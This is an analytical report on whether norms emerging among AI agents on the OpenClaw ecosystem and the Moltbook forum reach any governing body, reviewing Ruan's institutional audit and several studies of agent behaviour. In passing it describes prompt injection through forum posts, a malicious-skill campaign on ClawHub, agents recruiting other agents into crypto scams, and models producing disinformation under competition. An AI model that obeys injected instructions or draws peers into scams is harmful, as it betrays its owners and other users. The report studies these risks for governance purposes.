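# The missing channel between norms that emerge among AI agents and the bodies that govern them

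## AI agents that share public spaces, and what counts as a norm among them

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions for someone over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent chooses each step based on the result of the last. To rebook a flight, it might read the airline's email, open the website, compare fares, fill in the form and check that the confirmation arrives. The agent's owner (called the "principal" in much of the literature) is the person or organisation that deploys it and answers for what it does. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) reports that, at the end of 2025, no software agent set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers.

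Many AI agents work together in a pipeline that a single firm designs. An insurer might run one agent that reads claims, another that compares them with the policy and another that drafts the reply. The firm writes the agents' instructions, decides what each one passes to the others, and can redesign the pipeline when something goes wrong. In an open agent community, agents with many different owners interact in a shared space without a central coordinator, and each owner controls only their own agents. Researchers know much less about this setting. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) points out that earlier work mostly examined agents in structured tasks, because large populations of freely mixing agents hardly existed before 2026.

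### OpenClaw, ClawHub and Moltbook

The best-known open community grew up around OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. An agent framework is the program that connects a language model to tools, files and the owner's accounts. The programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, which was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and first released it in November 2025. Owners use it to keep up with email, deal with insurers and check in for flights, according to iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI*. It runs on the owner's machine and works with models from several companies.

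Steinberger joined OpenAI in early 2026, and the project passed to a foundation, which now operates as an American non-profit with full-time staff. OpenAI and the University of Michigan are among its donors. OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation described councils that work on agent identity, agent profiles, evaluation and use in companies, and added that Steinberger "keeps making the calls", especially the technical ones. In the same announcement, the project put its own growth at 4.5 million new agents a week. Development continues, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) documents a release from October.

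ClawHub is OpenClaw's registry of add-ons. Developers use it to publish "skills", packages that equip an agent for a new kind of task, and owners install them. Since a March 2026 release, OpenClaw has searched ClawHub before the general software registry npm when an owner installs a plugin, according to MPost's *OpenClaw Upgrades Its AI Arsenal And Closes Security Gaps In Latest Release* (2026). A harmful skill can therefore spread widely. OpenClaw has partnered with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal on skill security, according to a post listed on OpenClaw's *Peter Steinberger* page.

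Moltbook is the forum where these agents meet. It opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit. Agents write posts, comment, vote posts up or down and join topic communities called submolts, while humans may watch. Matt Schlicht built it in a weekend by prompting an AI to write the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*. Meta confirmed in March that it was buying the site. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* reported that existing users could stay "temporarily" and that a Meta executive said the attraction was a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". The site still seemed to be running on 6 November 2026, when *Quand les réseaux sociaux n'ont même plus besoin de nous* (Charles and Gherman, 2026) described it in the present tense.

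An agent joins Moltbook when its owner points it to a file of instructions. It receives an access key and a link that the owner can use to claim the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. Moltbook's documentation recommends that the agent return every 30 minutes to check notifications, read the feed, reply and vote. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), which describes this procedure, cautions that an agent may post without a new command each time while its owner still sets the goals and topics.

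The community's size depends on what one counts. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* gives the registered total at the time of the purchase, and the later figures come from Exame and from De Marzo and colleagues.

| What the figure counts | Number | Date or period | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | about 2.8 million | March 2026 | TechRadar |
| Registered agents | 2.92 million | 1 October 2026 | Exame |
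| Registered agents that an owner has claimed and verified | 214,000 | 1 October 2026 | Exame |
| Agents that posted or commented at least once | 184,909 | 27 January to 6 October 2026 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Agents active in the busiest week | about 124,000 | launch phase | De Marzo and colleagues |

Mass registration explains much of the gap. The security firm Wiz, whose investigation De Marzo and colleagues cite, found about 17,000 people behind the first 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 accounts each. It also found nothing on the site that stopped a script from creating accounts in bulk. The active agents made up 12 per cent of that older total and make up about 6 per cent of the October total. Verification records only that an owner completed the claim, not whether the agent wrote anything afterwards. The weekly number of active agents also fell by more than a factor of ten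 after the launch, which puts it below about 12,400, and only a few tens of new agents now start posting each day. A norm on Moltbook would therefore have to form among some thousands of agents, and a few very busy accounts write much of what those agents read.

### What makes a shared behaviour a norm

Thousands of agents can behave alike for reasons unrelated to norms, so a definition of norms needs to exclude such cases. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave a widely used definition in 2006. *Norms in the Wild*, a review of one of her later books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises norms as rules that people have a *conditional* preference to follow. They prefer to follow a rule if they expect that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think one should follow it (a normative expectation). Darius and colleagues add, in their summary of Bicchieri,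 that those others may also punish a breach.

Social norms matter most where interests partly conflict. Suppose two agents share a forum that slows down when both flood it with posts. Each owner gains 3 if both agents hold back and 1 if both flood. If only one floods, its owner gains 4 and the other gains 0. Without a norm, each agent does better for its owner by flooding, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or floods (1 rather than 0). So both flood, and each owner gains only 1.

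If each agent also gives weight to expectations, flooding loses 2 in value when the other agent holds back and thinks that everyone should. Against a partner that holds back, flooding is then worth 2 and holding back is worth 3. Against a partner that floods, flooding is still worth 1 and holding back 0. The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both agents hold back and one where both flood, and which one occurs depends on what each agent expects of the other. On Bicchieri's account, this is how norms turn a conflict of interest into a coordination problem, but only while the expectations hold. Once an agent has reason to think that the others have stopped holding back, the original incentives return.

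A convention can last without anyone disapproving of those who break it. If agents on a forum put the same tag on bug reports because everyone searches by that tag, an agent that chooses another tag merely goes unread. The practice continues because each agent does better by matching the rest. At the other extreme, a person follows a moral rule out of conviction, whatever others do. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that the literature often blurs norms and conventions, and itself treats the two words as interchangeable.

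AI agents can also behave alike because they run on the same language model and share its habits, which hardly happens among people. The blogger thezvi, in *Welcome to Moltbook*, passed on an observation from the site's first days that the posts soon looked like the generic things language models write when given no specific direction, and that about a third of the messages were duplicates. If a thousand agents all decline to run an unfamiliar command because their common model learned caution in training, each would decline just as firmly on its own, and would continue to decline in a forum where every other agent ran such commands. This uniform behavior is not a norm, because expectations play no part in it. The half-hourly visits to Moltbook are similar, except that their common cause is an instruction file.

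A practice that began as a habit can still become a norm. If the cautious agents begin to reproach incautious ones, and newcomers running on a different model become careful in response, then their behaviour depends on what others do and approve of.

For the purposes of the test, an agent "expects" something about others if it would act differently given different evidence about what they do and approve of. The test doesn't require an answer to the hard question of whether a language model has expectations as a person does.

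Much research on simulated agents uses a less demanding definition of a norm. In the strand of work that includes *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, a norm has emerged once a large enough fraction of agents follow it. A habit that agents share because they run on the same model would meet that definition immediately. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), a simulation with characters played by a language model, required somewhat more: most agents had to accept a standard as their own and plan by it. One longtime smoker, for example, gradually adopted "no smoking indoors". This is closer to Bicchieri's definition, though an agent that has accepted a standard for itself may no longer care what the others do. When a study reports that norms "emerged" among agents, readers need to check which definition it used.

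### Prescribed norms and emergent norms

Computer scientists who build multi-agent systems also classify norms by where they come from, and Darius and colleagues distinguish three approaches. In the prescriptive approach, a designer writes the norms as obligations, permissions and prohibitions and imposes them on the agents. In the emergent approach, agents gradually converge on norms that nobody wrote, by watching one another, imitating what works, and being rewarded or rebuked. Hybrid systems start from written norms and let more develop through use. Moltbook is closest to a hybrid, since any norms its agents develop are added to the platform's rules and their owners' instructions.

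A finer division, which Darius and colleagues take from a review by Cordova and colleagues, has four types:

- Institutional norms come from a formal mandate. Moltbook's public limit of one post every 30 minutes is an example.
- Interaction norms grow out of repeated local dealings, as when two agents that often work on the same thread settle into a regular order of reply.
- Social norms are expectations that a whole group endorses without having written them down.
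- Personal norms are standards that a single agent holds for itself, like the smoker's.

Only interaction norms and social norms count as emergent in this scheme. These labels don't fully match Bicchieri's, because she would call an interaction norm a convention if it only coordinates two agents and breaking it draws no disapproval. From here on, an emergent norm means a shared expectation about how agents should act that arose from their interaction and that no designer wrote.

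Agents' conduct on Moltbook can also differ from its written rules, so the rules alone are a poor guide to how agents behave there. Exame found three accounts that posted about every three minutes despite the 30-minute limit, but could not establish whether they had an exemption.

A norm isn't necessarily good because it emerged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* observes that many human norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. Darius and colleagues expect the same among agents, including norms that shut out newcomers who don't conform. A rule-making body might want to hear about an emergent norm so it can adopt or stop it.

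### Governance bodies, fiduciary bodies and channels

A governance body is an organisation that can make or enforce rules that bind agents or their owners. Government ministries are familiar examples. China's industry ministry has warned that an improperly configured OpenClaw exposes its users to cyberattacks and data breaches, iTnews reported. Companies that run platforms are also governance bodies, since they can close accounts.

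"Fiduciary" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In law, a fiduciary owes loyalty to a particular beneficiary, as a trustee does to the heirs or a lawyer to the client, and some writers want AI agents to owe their owners this duty. The sociologist Talcott Parsons used the word for the part of a society that keeps its basic values intact. In this report, a fiduciary body is one charged with keeping a community's basic values intact, and the legal sense is always labeled as such. The two can conflict, because an agent that is perfectly loyal to its owner may flood the forum on the owner's behalf, which a guardian of the community's values would want to prevent.

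A channel is a standing procedure that carries an observed norm to a governance or fiduciary body and obliges that body to respond. A journalist's article about a norm on Moltbook is not a channel, because the next norm may go unreported and no official has to answer the article. A complaints inbox is a standing arrangement, but it is not a channel either if its owner may delete the messages unread.

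Agents that read posts from strangers are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in a text and the agent treats them as a legitimate command. Suppose that a post on Moltbook offers a command for speeding up an agent, and several agents reply with a warning not to run commands that strangers post. Agents repeat the warning under later posts. After some weeks, agents that used to run such commands have stopped, and others rebuke an agent that recommends one. By Bicchieri's test, the forum now has a norm, which is useful because it reflects what the agents have learned about a real attack.

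Several organisations could act on the norm. OpenClaw's maintainers could make the software ask the owner before it runs a command from a forum post, Meta could label posts that contain commands, and a regulator could require either. But the norm exists only as a pattern across hundreds of comments. Nobody is responsible for noticing it or writing it up as a proposal, and if someone did, none of these organisations would have to reply.

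## The argument that a channel is missing

In the forum example, nobody had the job of reporting the norm against running strangers' commands. Anbang Ruan argues in *Governance by Design* (2026) that the problem is structural, and that the open agent world lacks a whole family of institutions, including the one that would report such a norm to people who can act on it.

Ruan works at the NetX Foundation and posted the preprint in April 2026. He uses Parsons' sociology to list the institutions an agent society needs, then counts how many of them OpenClaw and the projects around it have.

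### Parsons' four functions

Parsons held that every viable society has to do four things, whose initials give the scheme its name, AGIL. In Ruan's reading, a different part of society looks after each one:

- **Adaptation** means getting resources and making them usable, which is the work of the economy.
- **Goal attainment** means choosing common aims and mobilising people and money for them, which is the work of politics.
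- **Integration** means holding the members together, settling their disputes and keeping up shared norms. Parsons called the part that does this the societal community.
- **Latency** means preserving basic values and handing them on. This is the work of fiduciary institutions, such as families and schools.

The four parts form a hierarchy. Values shape the community's norms, the norms limit what politics may aim at, and politics sets the terms for the economy. Ruan compares this to a thermostat, whose setting contains hardly any energy but controls the furnace. For agents, human values would be the setting, and computing power and money would be the furnace. The lower levels also limit the higher ones. If language models can't reliably keep to a norm over a long series of tasks, no institution can usefully demand it of them.

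Each part also needs things from the others, and Parsons modeled these exchanges on money. He thought the three parts other than the economy had their own currencies. The currency of politics is power, the capacity to make binding decisions. In the community it is influence, which comes from a member's standing among the rest. In fiduciary institutions it is value-commitments, such as an oath of office. Ruan's equivalents among agents are micropayments, binding rules, reputation scores and certificates of an agent's alignment with shared values.

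The four parts form six pairs, and each pair has one flow in each direction, which gives twelve pathways. The community, for instance, uses its influence to bring demands and support to political bodies, and gets binding decisions and leadership in return. Ruan writes that a political body that never receives such demands "governs without constituency".

### The route a norm would take

Ruan applies the four functions again inside each part, which yields sixteen institutions. Courts handle integration inside the community by settling disputes about its own rules. A legislature handles it inside politics by turning competing interests into one decision. Inside the fiduciary part, integration falls to an institution he calls "Moral and Communal". Agents sometimes regulate each other informally, by cautioning a peer or challenging a risky proposal. The Moral and Communal institution would feed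 these interventions into a structured process with "escalation pathways to human oversight".

On the forum from the earlier example, the Moral and Communal institution would record that agents now rebuke those who recommend strangers' commands, and would report this to people. Another fiduciary body would judge whether the norm fits the community's basic values. If it did, political bodies could write it into the rules, and the community's enforcement arm could warn or suspend agents that break it. Ruan finds this route broken in three places:

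- The Moral and Communal institution hardly exists. Moltbook gives agents somewhere to interact, but nobody collects the norms that appear there or passes them to anyone.
- Influence does not flow from the community to political bodies. Ruan scores this pathway "absent" because he found no procedure by which a community's grievance sets off a decision.
- Between the community and fiduciary bodies he found a beginning, which he labels "proto-emergent". A disputed study reported that agents on Moltbook reproach others for risky posts, but no fiduciary body receives the reproaches.

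Ruan thinks norms among agents are worth collecting. Agents that caution each other do some of a guardian's work without being asked, but they do it inconsistently and where people can't see it. He also expects that agents will pick up attitudes from their peers that no owner gave them. An owner might train an agent to be cautious and then find that it has learned to be less cautious from other agents on the forum. People can't correct or learn from such a change if they don't know about it.

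Ruan's main worked example is an attack on ClawHub. In January 2026 the security firm Koi.ai found 1,184 malicious skills there, all using the same control servers. The OpenClaw project brought in VirusTotal to scan skills, let its staff hide bad ones, and began hiding skills automatically after three strikes. The attacker lost no money and could return with any GitHub account more than a week old. In the response Ruan would have wanted, a fiduciary body classifies the attack as a breach of the community's values, the community expels the attacker under a lasting identity, political bodies amend the constitution, and the attacker forfeits a deposit.

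This example is better evidence of missing enforcement than of a missing channel for norms. Everyone already agrees that skills shouldn't steal from their users, and the problem is enforcing that value. An emergent norm starts among the agents and has to reach the bodies that govern them.

### How Ruan scored OpenClaw

The count covers OpenClaw itself and more than fifty projects around it, including wallets, job markets for agents, forums and voting experiments. It uses public evidence up to March 2026. Ruan asks four yes-or-no questions about each of the sixteen institutions, which makes 64 items:

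- Does it have the technical means to work?
- Does it actually operate?
- Does it coordinate with neighbouring institutions?
- Does it rest on written values or principles?

A mechanism counts as a yes only if it has a published specification or dedicated infrastructure, a record of use, and a purpose specific to governance. OpenClaw's handling of software vulnerabilities through GitHub's security advisories meets all three criteria, since the procedure is public, has dealt with particular vulnerabilities, and exists for governance. A Reddit thread about the project's future doesn't count, because Reddit is a general-purpose site.

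Two researchers trained in Parsons' theory scored all the items separately and then discussed their differences. Ruan reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for their agreement, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table gives each institution's score out of four. The columns are the four functions as they apply inside each part of society.

| Part of society | Adaptation | Goal attainment | Integration | Latency | Total |
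| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | Investment: 1 | Production: 2 | Entrepreneurial: 1 | Economic Commitments: 1 | 5 of 16 |
| Politics | Administrative: 0 | Executive: 2 | Legislative: 1 | Authority and Legitimation: 0 | 3 of 16 |
| Community | Allocative and Interest: 0 | Citizenship and Enforcement: 2 | Judicial: 0 | Normative Base: 1 | 3 of 16 |
| Fiduciary | Educational: 0 | Kinship and Socialization: 0 | Moral and Communal: 1 | Ultimate Cultural: 0 | 1 of 16 |

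Twelve of the 64 items, or 19 per cent, are present. Nine of the sixteen institutions have the technical means to work and three operate, but none coordinates with another or rests on written values. Ruan finds that none of the twelve pathways works, though three show early signs of activity. The other nine are absent. He concludes that OpenClaw is "not yet a social system" in Parsons' sense.

### What the scores can bear

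The zero for coordination does not hold under Ruan's own sensitivity check. He lists eight doubtful items. Scoring them all against OpenClaw removes one yes and lowers the total to 11, while scoring them all in its favour adds seven and raises the total to 19, or 30 per cent. Ruan claims that coordination stays at zero even then, but two of the seven added items are coordination items, which makes the score 2 of 16. They are the link between ClawHub and VirusTotal and the joint handling of vulnerabilities across GitHub and VirusTotal. The other five concern whether an institution operates, and they raise that count from 3 to 8. Ruan's statement that OpenClaw has "almost no active governance" therefore depends heavily on how one scores the doubtful items.

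The two coordination items also fall on the relevant boundary, between community and politics. One belongs to the community's enforcement institution and the other to the political executive. Ruan says that a working pathway needs institutions on both sides that can operate and do, coordination in at least one of them, and written norms at the receiving end. Under generous scoring, this boundary would lack only the written norms. But the reports that cross it are about malware. A scanner can flag a dangerous skill, but it won't detect that agents have begun to disapprove of something. So I think Ruan's diagnosis holds up better for emergent norms than for coordination in general.

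Applying Ruan's criteria consistently would also lower the fiduciary score from 1 to 0 of 16. He bases the single yes on Moltbook being a place where agents interact, but he gives Reddit and Discord no such credit because, he argues, social media are not governance infrastructure.

The zero for pathways adds little to the other results, because a pathway by definition needs both coordination and written norms, and no institution scored on either. The zero also fits poorly with his account of Virtuals Protocol, one of the projects in his survey. He credits its token-voting scheme with a working link between economy, politics and community.

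The reported kappa of 0.82 also looks too high. Ruan explains that the eight doubtful items came from initial disagreements between the two raters. If they disagreed on 8 of 64 items, they agreed on 87.5 per cent. Most answers are no, so two raters who answered no this often would agree on about 64 per cent of items by chance. Kappa is then (0.875 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.65. A kappa of 0.82 would allow only about four disagreements. The raters still agreed far more often than they would have by chance.

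Finally, the scores describe the situation in March 2026. Ruan scored the administrative institution at zero because OpenClaw had announced its foundation but not yet set it up. The foundation is now operating, so the institution would probably earn at least one yes today, but none of the foundation's announced councils has the task of collecting norms.

### Why nobody builds these institutions

Ruan argues that developers don't build fiduciary institutions because these earn nothing. A company that builds a payment system can charge for each payment, but one that checks whether thousands of strangers' agents still respect shared values has no obvious customer, even if the checks would benefit everyone. Developers therefore build wallets and marketplaces instead.

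Ruan supports this with a second survey, of five layers of tools for agents: protocols, wallets, job markets, social networks and voting experiments. Dozens of separate teams built these tools, and he finds the same pattern throughout. Economic tools are plentiful, identity tools exist in an early form, and nearly all the fiduciary institutions are missing. Of the social networks he writes, "No mechanism routing norms to governance". He concludes that the market, rather than OpenClaw's youth, causes the gap.

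The second survey can't support that conclusion by itself. It largely covers the same projects as the first, including Moltbook, the payment protocol x402, the agent wallets and the voting experiment MoltDAO, so it mostly reclassifies the same evidence. Nearly all the tools are also new. Google released its protocol for communication between agents in April 2025, and the identity standard that Ruan discusses most went live in January 2026. If every project is new, either youth or lack of revenue could explain the gap. An older ecosystem that still had no fiduciary institutions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

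The economic reasoning is still plausible, because whoever builds such institutions bears the cost while everyone benefits. Ruan responds to the funding problem by arguing that public bodies already pay for similar work, such as AI safety testing and cybersecurity monitoring, but lack a way for that work to reach agents on the open internet.

### The roadmap and the institution it leaves out

Ruan wants to build the institutions while OpenClaw is still simple. He points to ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names, which started in 1998 when the internet had about 150 million users. Institutions that come early, he argues, last better than those that have to overcome settled habits. He concedes that ICANN had the United States government behind it, which OpenClaw doesn't. His roadmap has four tiers:

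1. A constitution that software can read, and a membership system with graded rights and penalties.
2. Continuous monitoring of agents' values, tests for new agents before they enter shared spaces, and certificates for skills.
3. An appeals process, a formal procedure for proposing and voting on rules, and forums for deliberation.
4. Rules for a common treasury and for shared technical standards.

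The OpenClaw Foundation would organize the drafting of the constitution, and national AI safety institutes would help with the second tier. Ruan estimates the initial cost at $1 million to $5 million a year, compared with about $150 million for ICANN. Small fees on skills and payments could cover part of the cost. He warns that carrying out only part of the plan may be worse than doing nothing. For example, a membership system without an appeals process could expel agents and leave their owners with nowhere to complain.

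These tiers cover ten of the sixteen institutions and leave out the Moral and Communal institution, the one that would carry norms. Ruan's appendices don't provide a design for it either. They group it with the institutions that depend on social consensus and can't run on code alone, and they repeat that nothing carries Moltbook's norms upward. But they don't specify who would staff it, what would count as a norm, or who would have to reply.

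Two other items on the roadmap come close to providing a channel. The deliberation forums would let users and operators raise a norm, if one of them had noticed it. The value monitoring would sample what agents do and call in human reviewers when the agents' behaviour shifts beyond a set limit. If agents on a forum stopped running strangers' commands, the monitoring might well detect the shift. But the reviewers would be checking whether the agents had drifted from the community's agreed values, so they could easily treat a useful new norm as a fault because nobody had written it down beforehand. For the monitoring to work as a channel, the reviewers would need to consider whether the norm deserves adoption.

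The order of the tiers causes a related problem. Ruan's hierarchy puts values first, and he says the constitution depends on them, yet he places the constitution in the first tier and the institution that defines and guards the values in the second. He suggests existing laws and standards bodies could supply values in the meantime. That may work for values people have already written into law, but a norm that agents have just developed won't be in any statute.

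### Objections and Ruan's replies

Ruan studied a single ecosystem, and he calls his findings "illustrative rather than validated". Besides the second survey, he cites Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. Her eight design principles match eight of his sixteen institutions, none of them fiduciary. He takes this as an independent sign that fiduciary institutions don't arise by themselves, but it could also be evidence that communities can govern themselves without them. Ruan reasonably replies that Ostrom's communities already had values in common, while the agents of unconnected owners may not, but this distinction doesn't give him a second case.

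He expects both the fiduciary and the political institutions to score below 25 per cent in at least three of four ecosystems that grew without a plan. He says an unplanned ecosystem that scored above 50 per cent on both would prove him wrong. OpenClaw fits his prediction on the baseline count but not on the generous one, where its political institutions score exactly 25 per cent.

Several of Ruan's facts about Moltbook come from preprints that haven't been peer reviewed. He answers that his list of institutions doesn't depend on them and that he would revise the affected scores. This is fair for most of the 64 items, which rest on public records of software and projects, but less convincing for emergent norms. If Moltbook's agents don't really hold each other to any norms, the "proto-emergent" rating would no longer hold, and there would be little for the missing channel to carry to governing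 bodies.

Ruan's proposals rely heavily on blockchains. Owners would put down deposits and lose them if their agents misbehave, identities would be recorded on a public ledger, and parts of the constitution would run as code. NetX has an interest in this approach, since *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) fits the company's own AI platform and public blockchain into Parsons' scheme. Most of the functions on Ruan's list don't need a blockchain; an appeals panel, for example, could work by email.

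Ruan prefers these tools for a technical reason, which he gives in reply to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann held that the economy, law and politics each run on their own logic, so none can simply instruct another. A market, for example, reacts to prices whatever values a constitution proclaims. Ruan replies that code can enforce the hierarchy directly, because a payment that breaks the rules won't go through. He limits this claim to institutions that code can run, and says that all four fiduciary institutions depend on human judgement and consensus. His preferred tools therefore help least with carrying norms, and a reader can reject them and still accept his diagnosis that a channel is missing.

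The hardest objection is that functionalism assumes what it is meant to show. If a theory starts from the premise that every society needs sixteen institutions, any society with fewer will look deficient. Ruan concedes a good deal in reply. He calls the sixteen institutions an organising "heuristic" and a checklist, and describes the claim that all of them are necessary as an untested design recommendation. An ecosystem that maintained cooperation and human alignment for years without fiduciary institutions would weaken his case. He also accepts that the scheme tends to favour stability over change, but thinks this does little harm where no institutions yet exist to resist change.

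I think this reply saves the checklist but weakens the verdict that OpenClaw isn't a social system, since that verdict depends on the definition. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) also denies that an open network of agents is a society if the agents share no protocol, norms or way of settling disputes. But its standard is easier to meet, because a platform can create these shared conditions by setting rules for interaction, enforcing disclosure or penalising manipulation. Moltbook has rules for posting and a procedure for linking agents to owners, so it might well meet this standard while failing Ruan's.

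The case for a channel doesn't depend on Parsons, however. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) starts from theories of deliberation, parliamentary procedure, Ostrom's work and corporate standards for AI, and also concludes that agent communities must be able to escalate matters to humans. Neither argument shows how much harm the lack of a channel does. That would require cases in which a norm existed, nobody passed it on, and somebody suffered as a result.

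### De Mooy's argument about what spreads between models

In *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, Michelle De Mooy (2026), an independent researcher in Washington, makes a similar complaint with a different argument. She objects to rules that examine one AI model at a time by looking at its training data, outputs and known failures. She argues that these rules miss harm that comes from the way systems interact, even when each system would pass its own test.

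On ClawHub, for example, malicious agents have posed as friendly characters and recruited other agents into cryptocurrency scams. Testing each recruited agent alone would not have predicted this. De Mooy also cites, via the writer Jing Wang, a Stanford study in which models competing for attention produced more disinformation even though they were instructed to be truthful.

She describes three ways in which behaviour spreads:

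- **Sequential influence** runs through training. A model that learns from another model's outputs also picks up its phrasing, its caution and its habits of refusal, and may pass them on to models trained on its own outputs.
- **Emergent coordination** arises when agents deal with each other repeatedly and settle on shared conventions that nobody programmed.
- **Cultural transmission** keeps themes, metaphors and styles of refusal in circulation across many systems, because models train on one another's outputs.

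Only emergent coordination can produce emergent norms. The other two mostly give models shared habits through training. In De Mooy's hypothetical example, a popular model answers questions about public policy in a confident, technical tone and leaves out the trade-offs. Developers train other models on its answers, and soon many systems treat political disagreements as problems with one correct solution. No single answer is false, but public debate becomes narrower. This can happen without the agents ever interacting, so a procedure that collected norms from forums would not detect it.

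The gap she describes is therefore wider than Ruan's. A regulator would have to compare many models over time, and trace which learned from which, to find habits that spread through training. Finding norms would require someone to watch how agents treat each other. A body that did one of these jobs might not be able to do the other.

De Mooy's case against existing practice is uneven. She describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent Steinberger a cease-and-desist letter while unsafe installations of OpenClaw were multiplying. He had to rename the project and cut any association with Claude, and the software kept spreading under its new name. She considers this a near-perfect example of a company treating an ecosystem's problem as a problem with one product. But a forced name change could hardly have made the software safer under any system of rules. Her stronger point is that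 laws such as the EU's AI Act place most duties on whoever provides or uses a particular system, so nobody is clearly responsible for a pattern that many systems share.

De Mooy wants people to design governance for these interactions now, because the same mechanisms can spread good habits as well as bad ones. She accepts Wang's finding that agents on Moltbook mostly follow their initial instructions and don't adapt to each other, so she doesn't claim that emergent coordination already happens there. She considers the work urgent because she expects it to start once agents with lasting memory become common. OpenClaw's design includes such memory.

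## The argument that agents have few norms to pass on

De Mooy expects shared conventions to appear on Moltbook once agents with lasting memory are common. Sceptics conclude from the same observation that governance bodies don't need a channel for norms. If agents don't respond to each other, whatever they have in common comes from their language models, their instruction files or their owners, and a governance body can learn about these by asking the companies and people responsible. A channel could even do harm if the body mistook one owner's script for the view of a community.

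According to this argument, agents on Moltbook hardly influence one another, and people produced much of what looked like collective behaviour there. The main evidence for both claims comes from the site's first two weeks. The evidence against them comes mostly from laboratory games and from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents developed common practices within days.

### Agents that talk without adapting

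Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, examined everything they could observe on Moltbook from its launch to 8 February 2026, which came to 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents and about 1.8 million comments by 18,285 agents. They looked for socialisation, which they defined as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction in the community and goes beyond the drift the agent would show anyway.

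They measured change with a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the posts' meanings diverge.

One test asked whether agents learn from votes. Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks, for example of ten, and picked out the most popular and least popular 30 per cent of each block. An agent that learns from votes should write its next block more like its popular posts and less like its unpopular ones. Their score for this is

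net progress = change in distance from the unpopular posts − change in distance from the popular posts.

Suppose an agent's posts are on average 0.30 away from both the popular and the unpopular posts. In the next block, they are 0.25 away from the popular posts and 0.36 away from the unpopular ones. Net progress is the change in distance from the unpopular posts minus the change in distance from the popular ones, which is 0.06 − (−0.05) = 0.11. The positive score means the agent moved in the direction the votes favoured. Li and colleagues compared the real scores with scores from randomly shuffled votes. Both sets centred on zero and overlapped almost completely, and the result was the same when they compared word sequences instead of meanings.

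Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent's posts became more like a post it had commented on. Comparing, for example, the twenty posts before the comment with the twenty after, they found no more movement towards that post than towards a random post from the same day. They also split the history of every agent with at least ten posts into an early half and a late half. Most agents had changed little, and the busiest had changed least. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to have moved away from the community's average as towards it.

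The community had no recognised leaders either. Only a handful of agents stood out in each day's network of comments, and these changed from day to day. Li and colleagues then posted 45 requests for recommendations, asking for instance who the most influential users were. Fifteen requests received any comment, five received a comment that named a user or post, and one received valid references, which were inconsistent with each other.

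These results are good evidence that agents did not influence what others wrote about, but weaker evidence about norms, because a norm can change what agents do without changing their topics. In the example of a forum where agents learn not to run strangers' commands, an agent that stops running them may go on posting about cryptography and poetry, and its embeddings would hardly change. Averages could also hide a single submolt whose members do adapt to each other. An agent can learn from votes only if its software shows them to it and it remembers them when it next writes.

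Other researchers have found that agents do respond to votes. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which reviews work on the site, lists as a known effect that agents "shift content toward upvoted patterns". Li and colleagues themselves saw a common format for minting crypto tokens spread across thousands of posts. They read this as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when a reward depends on it, even without a stable social structure.

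### People and scripts behind the accounts

The token posts also illustrate the sceptics' second claim, because it is hard to tell whether agents or their owners started them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) tried to separate the two by timing, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over the site's first fourteen days. At the time, OpenClaw agents checked Moltbook on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. An owner who prompts the agent at odd moments makes those intervals uneven.

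Unevenness is measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, has a coefficient of 0.25. Ning Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

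The share of agents classified as autonomous is probably an underestimate. The schedule determines when an agent visits, but the agent decides whether to post. If it posts on a random share p of its visits, its coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its visits gets about 0.71 and counts as ambiguous, even though nobody intervened. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits.

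Random skipping can't raise the coefficient above 1, so it doesn't explain the human-influenced group. An outage might explain it, and Moltbook had one after a security breach. An agent that posts twenty times, four hours apart except for one 48-hour gap, has a coefficient of about 1.6 if the calculation includes the gap.

Ning Li relies on this outage to validate the method. All agents had to log in again afterwards, and 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Ning Li concludes that accounts run by people came back first. But the paper also reports that the autonomous share jumped from 9.2 per cent before the outage to 47.9 per cent in the days after it, and attributes the jump to scheduled agents returning before people did. The paper also describes a 44-hour outage, but the times it gives are 68 hours apart, and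 Li and colleagues counted nearly 20,000 active agents on 2 February, a day before the stated restart. The percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

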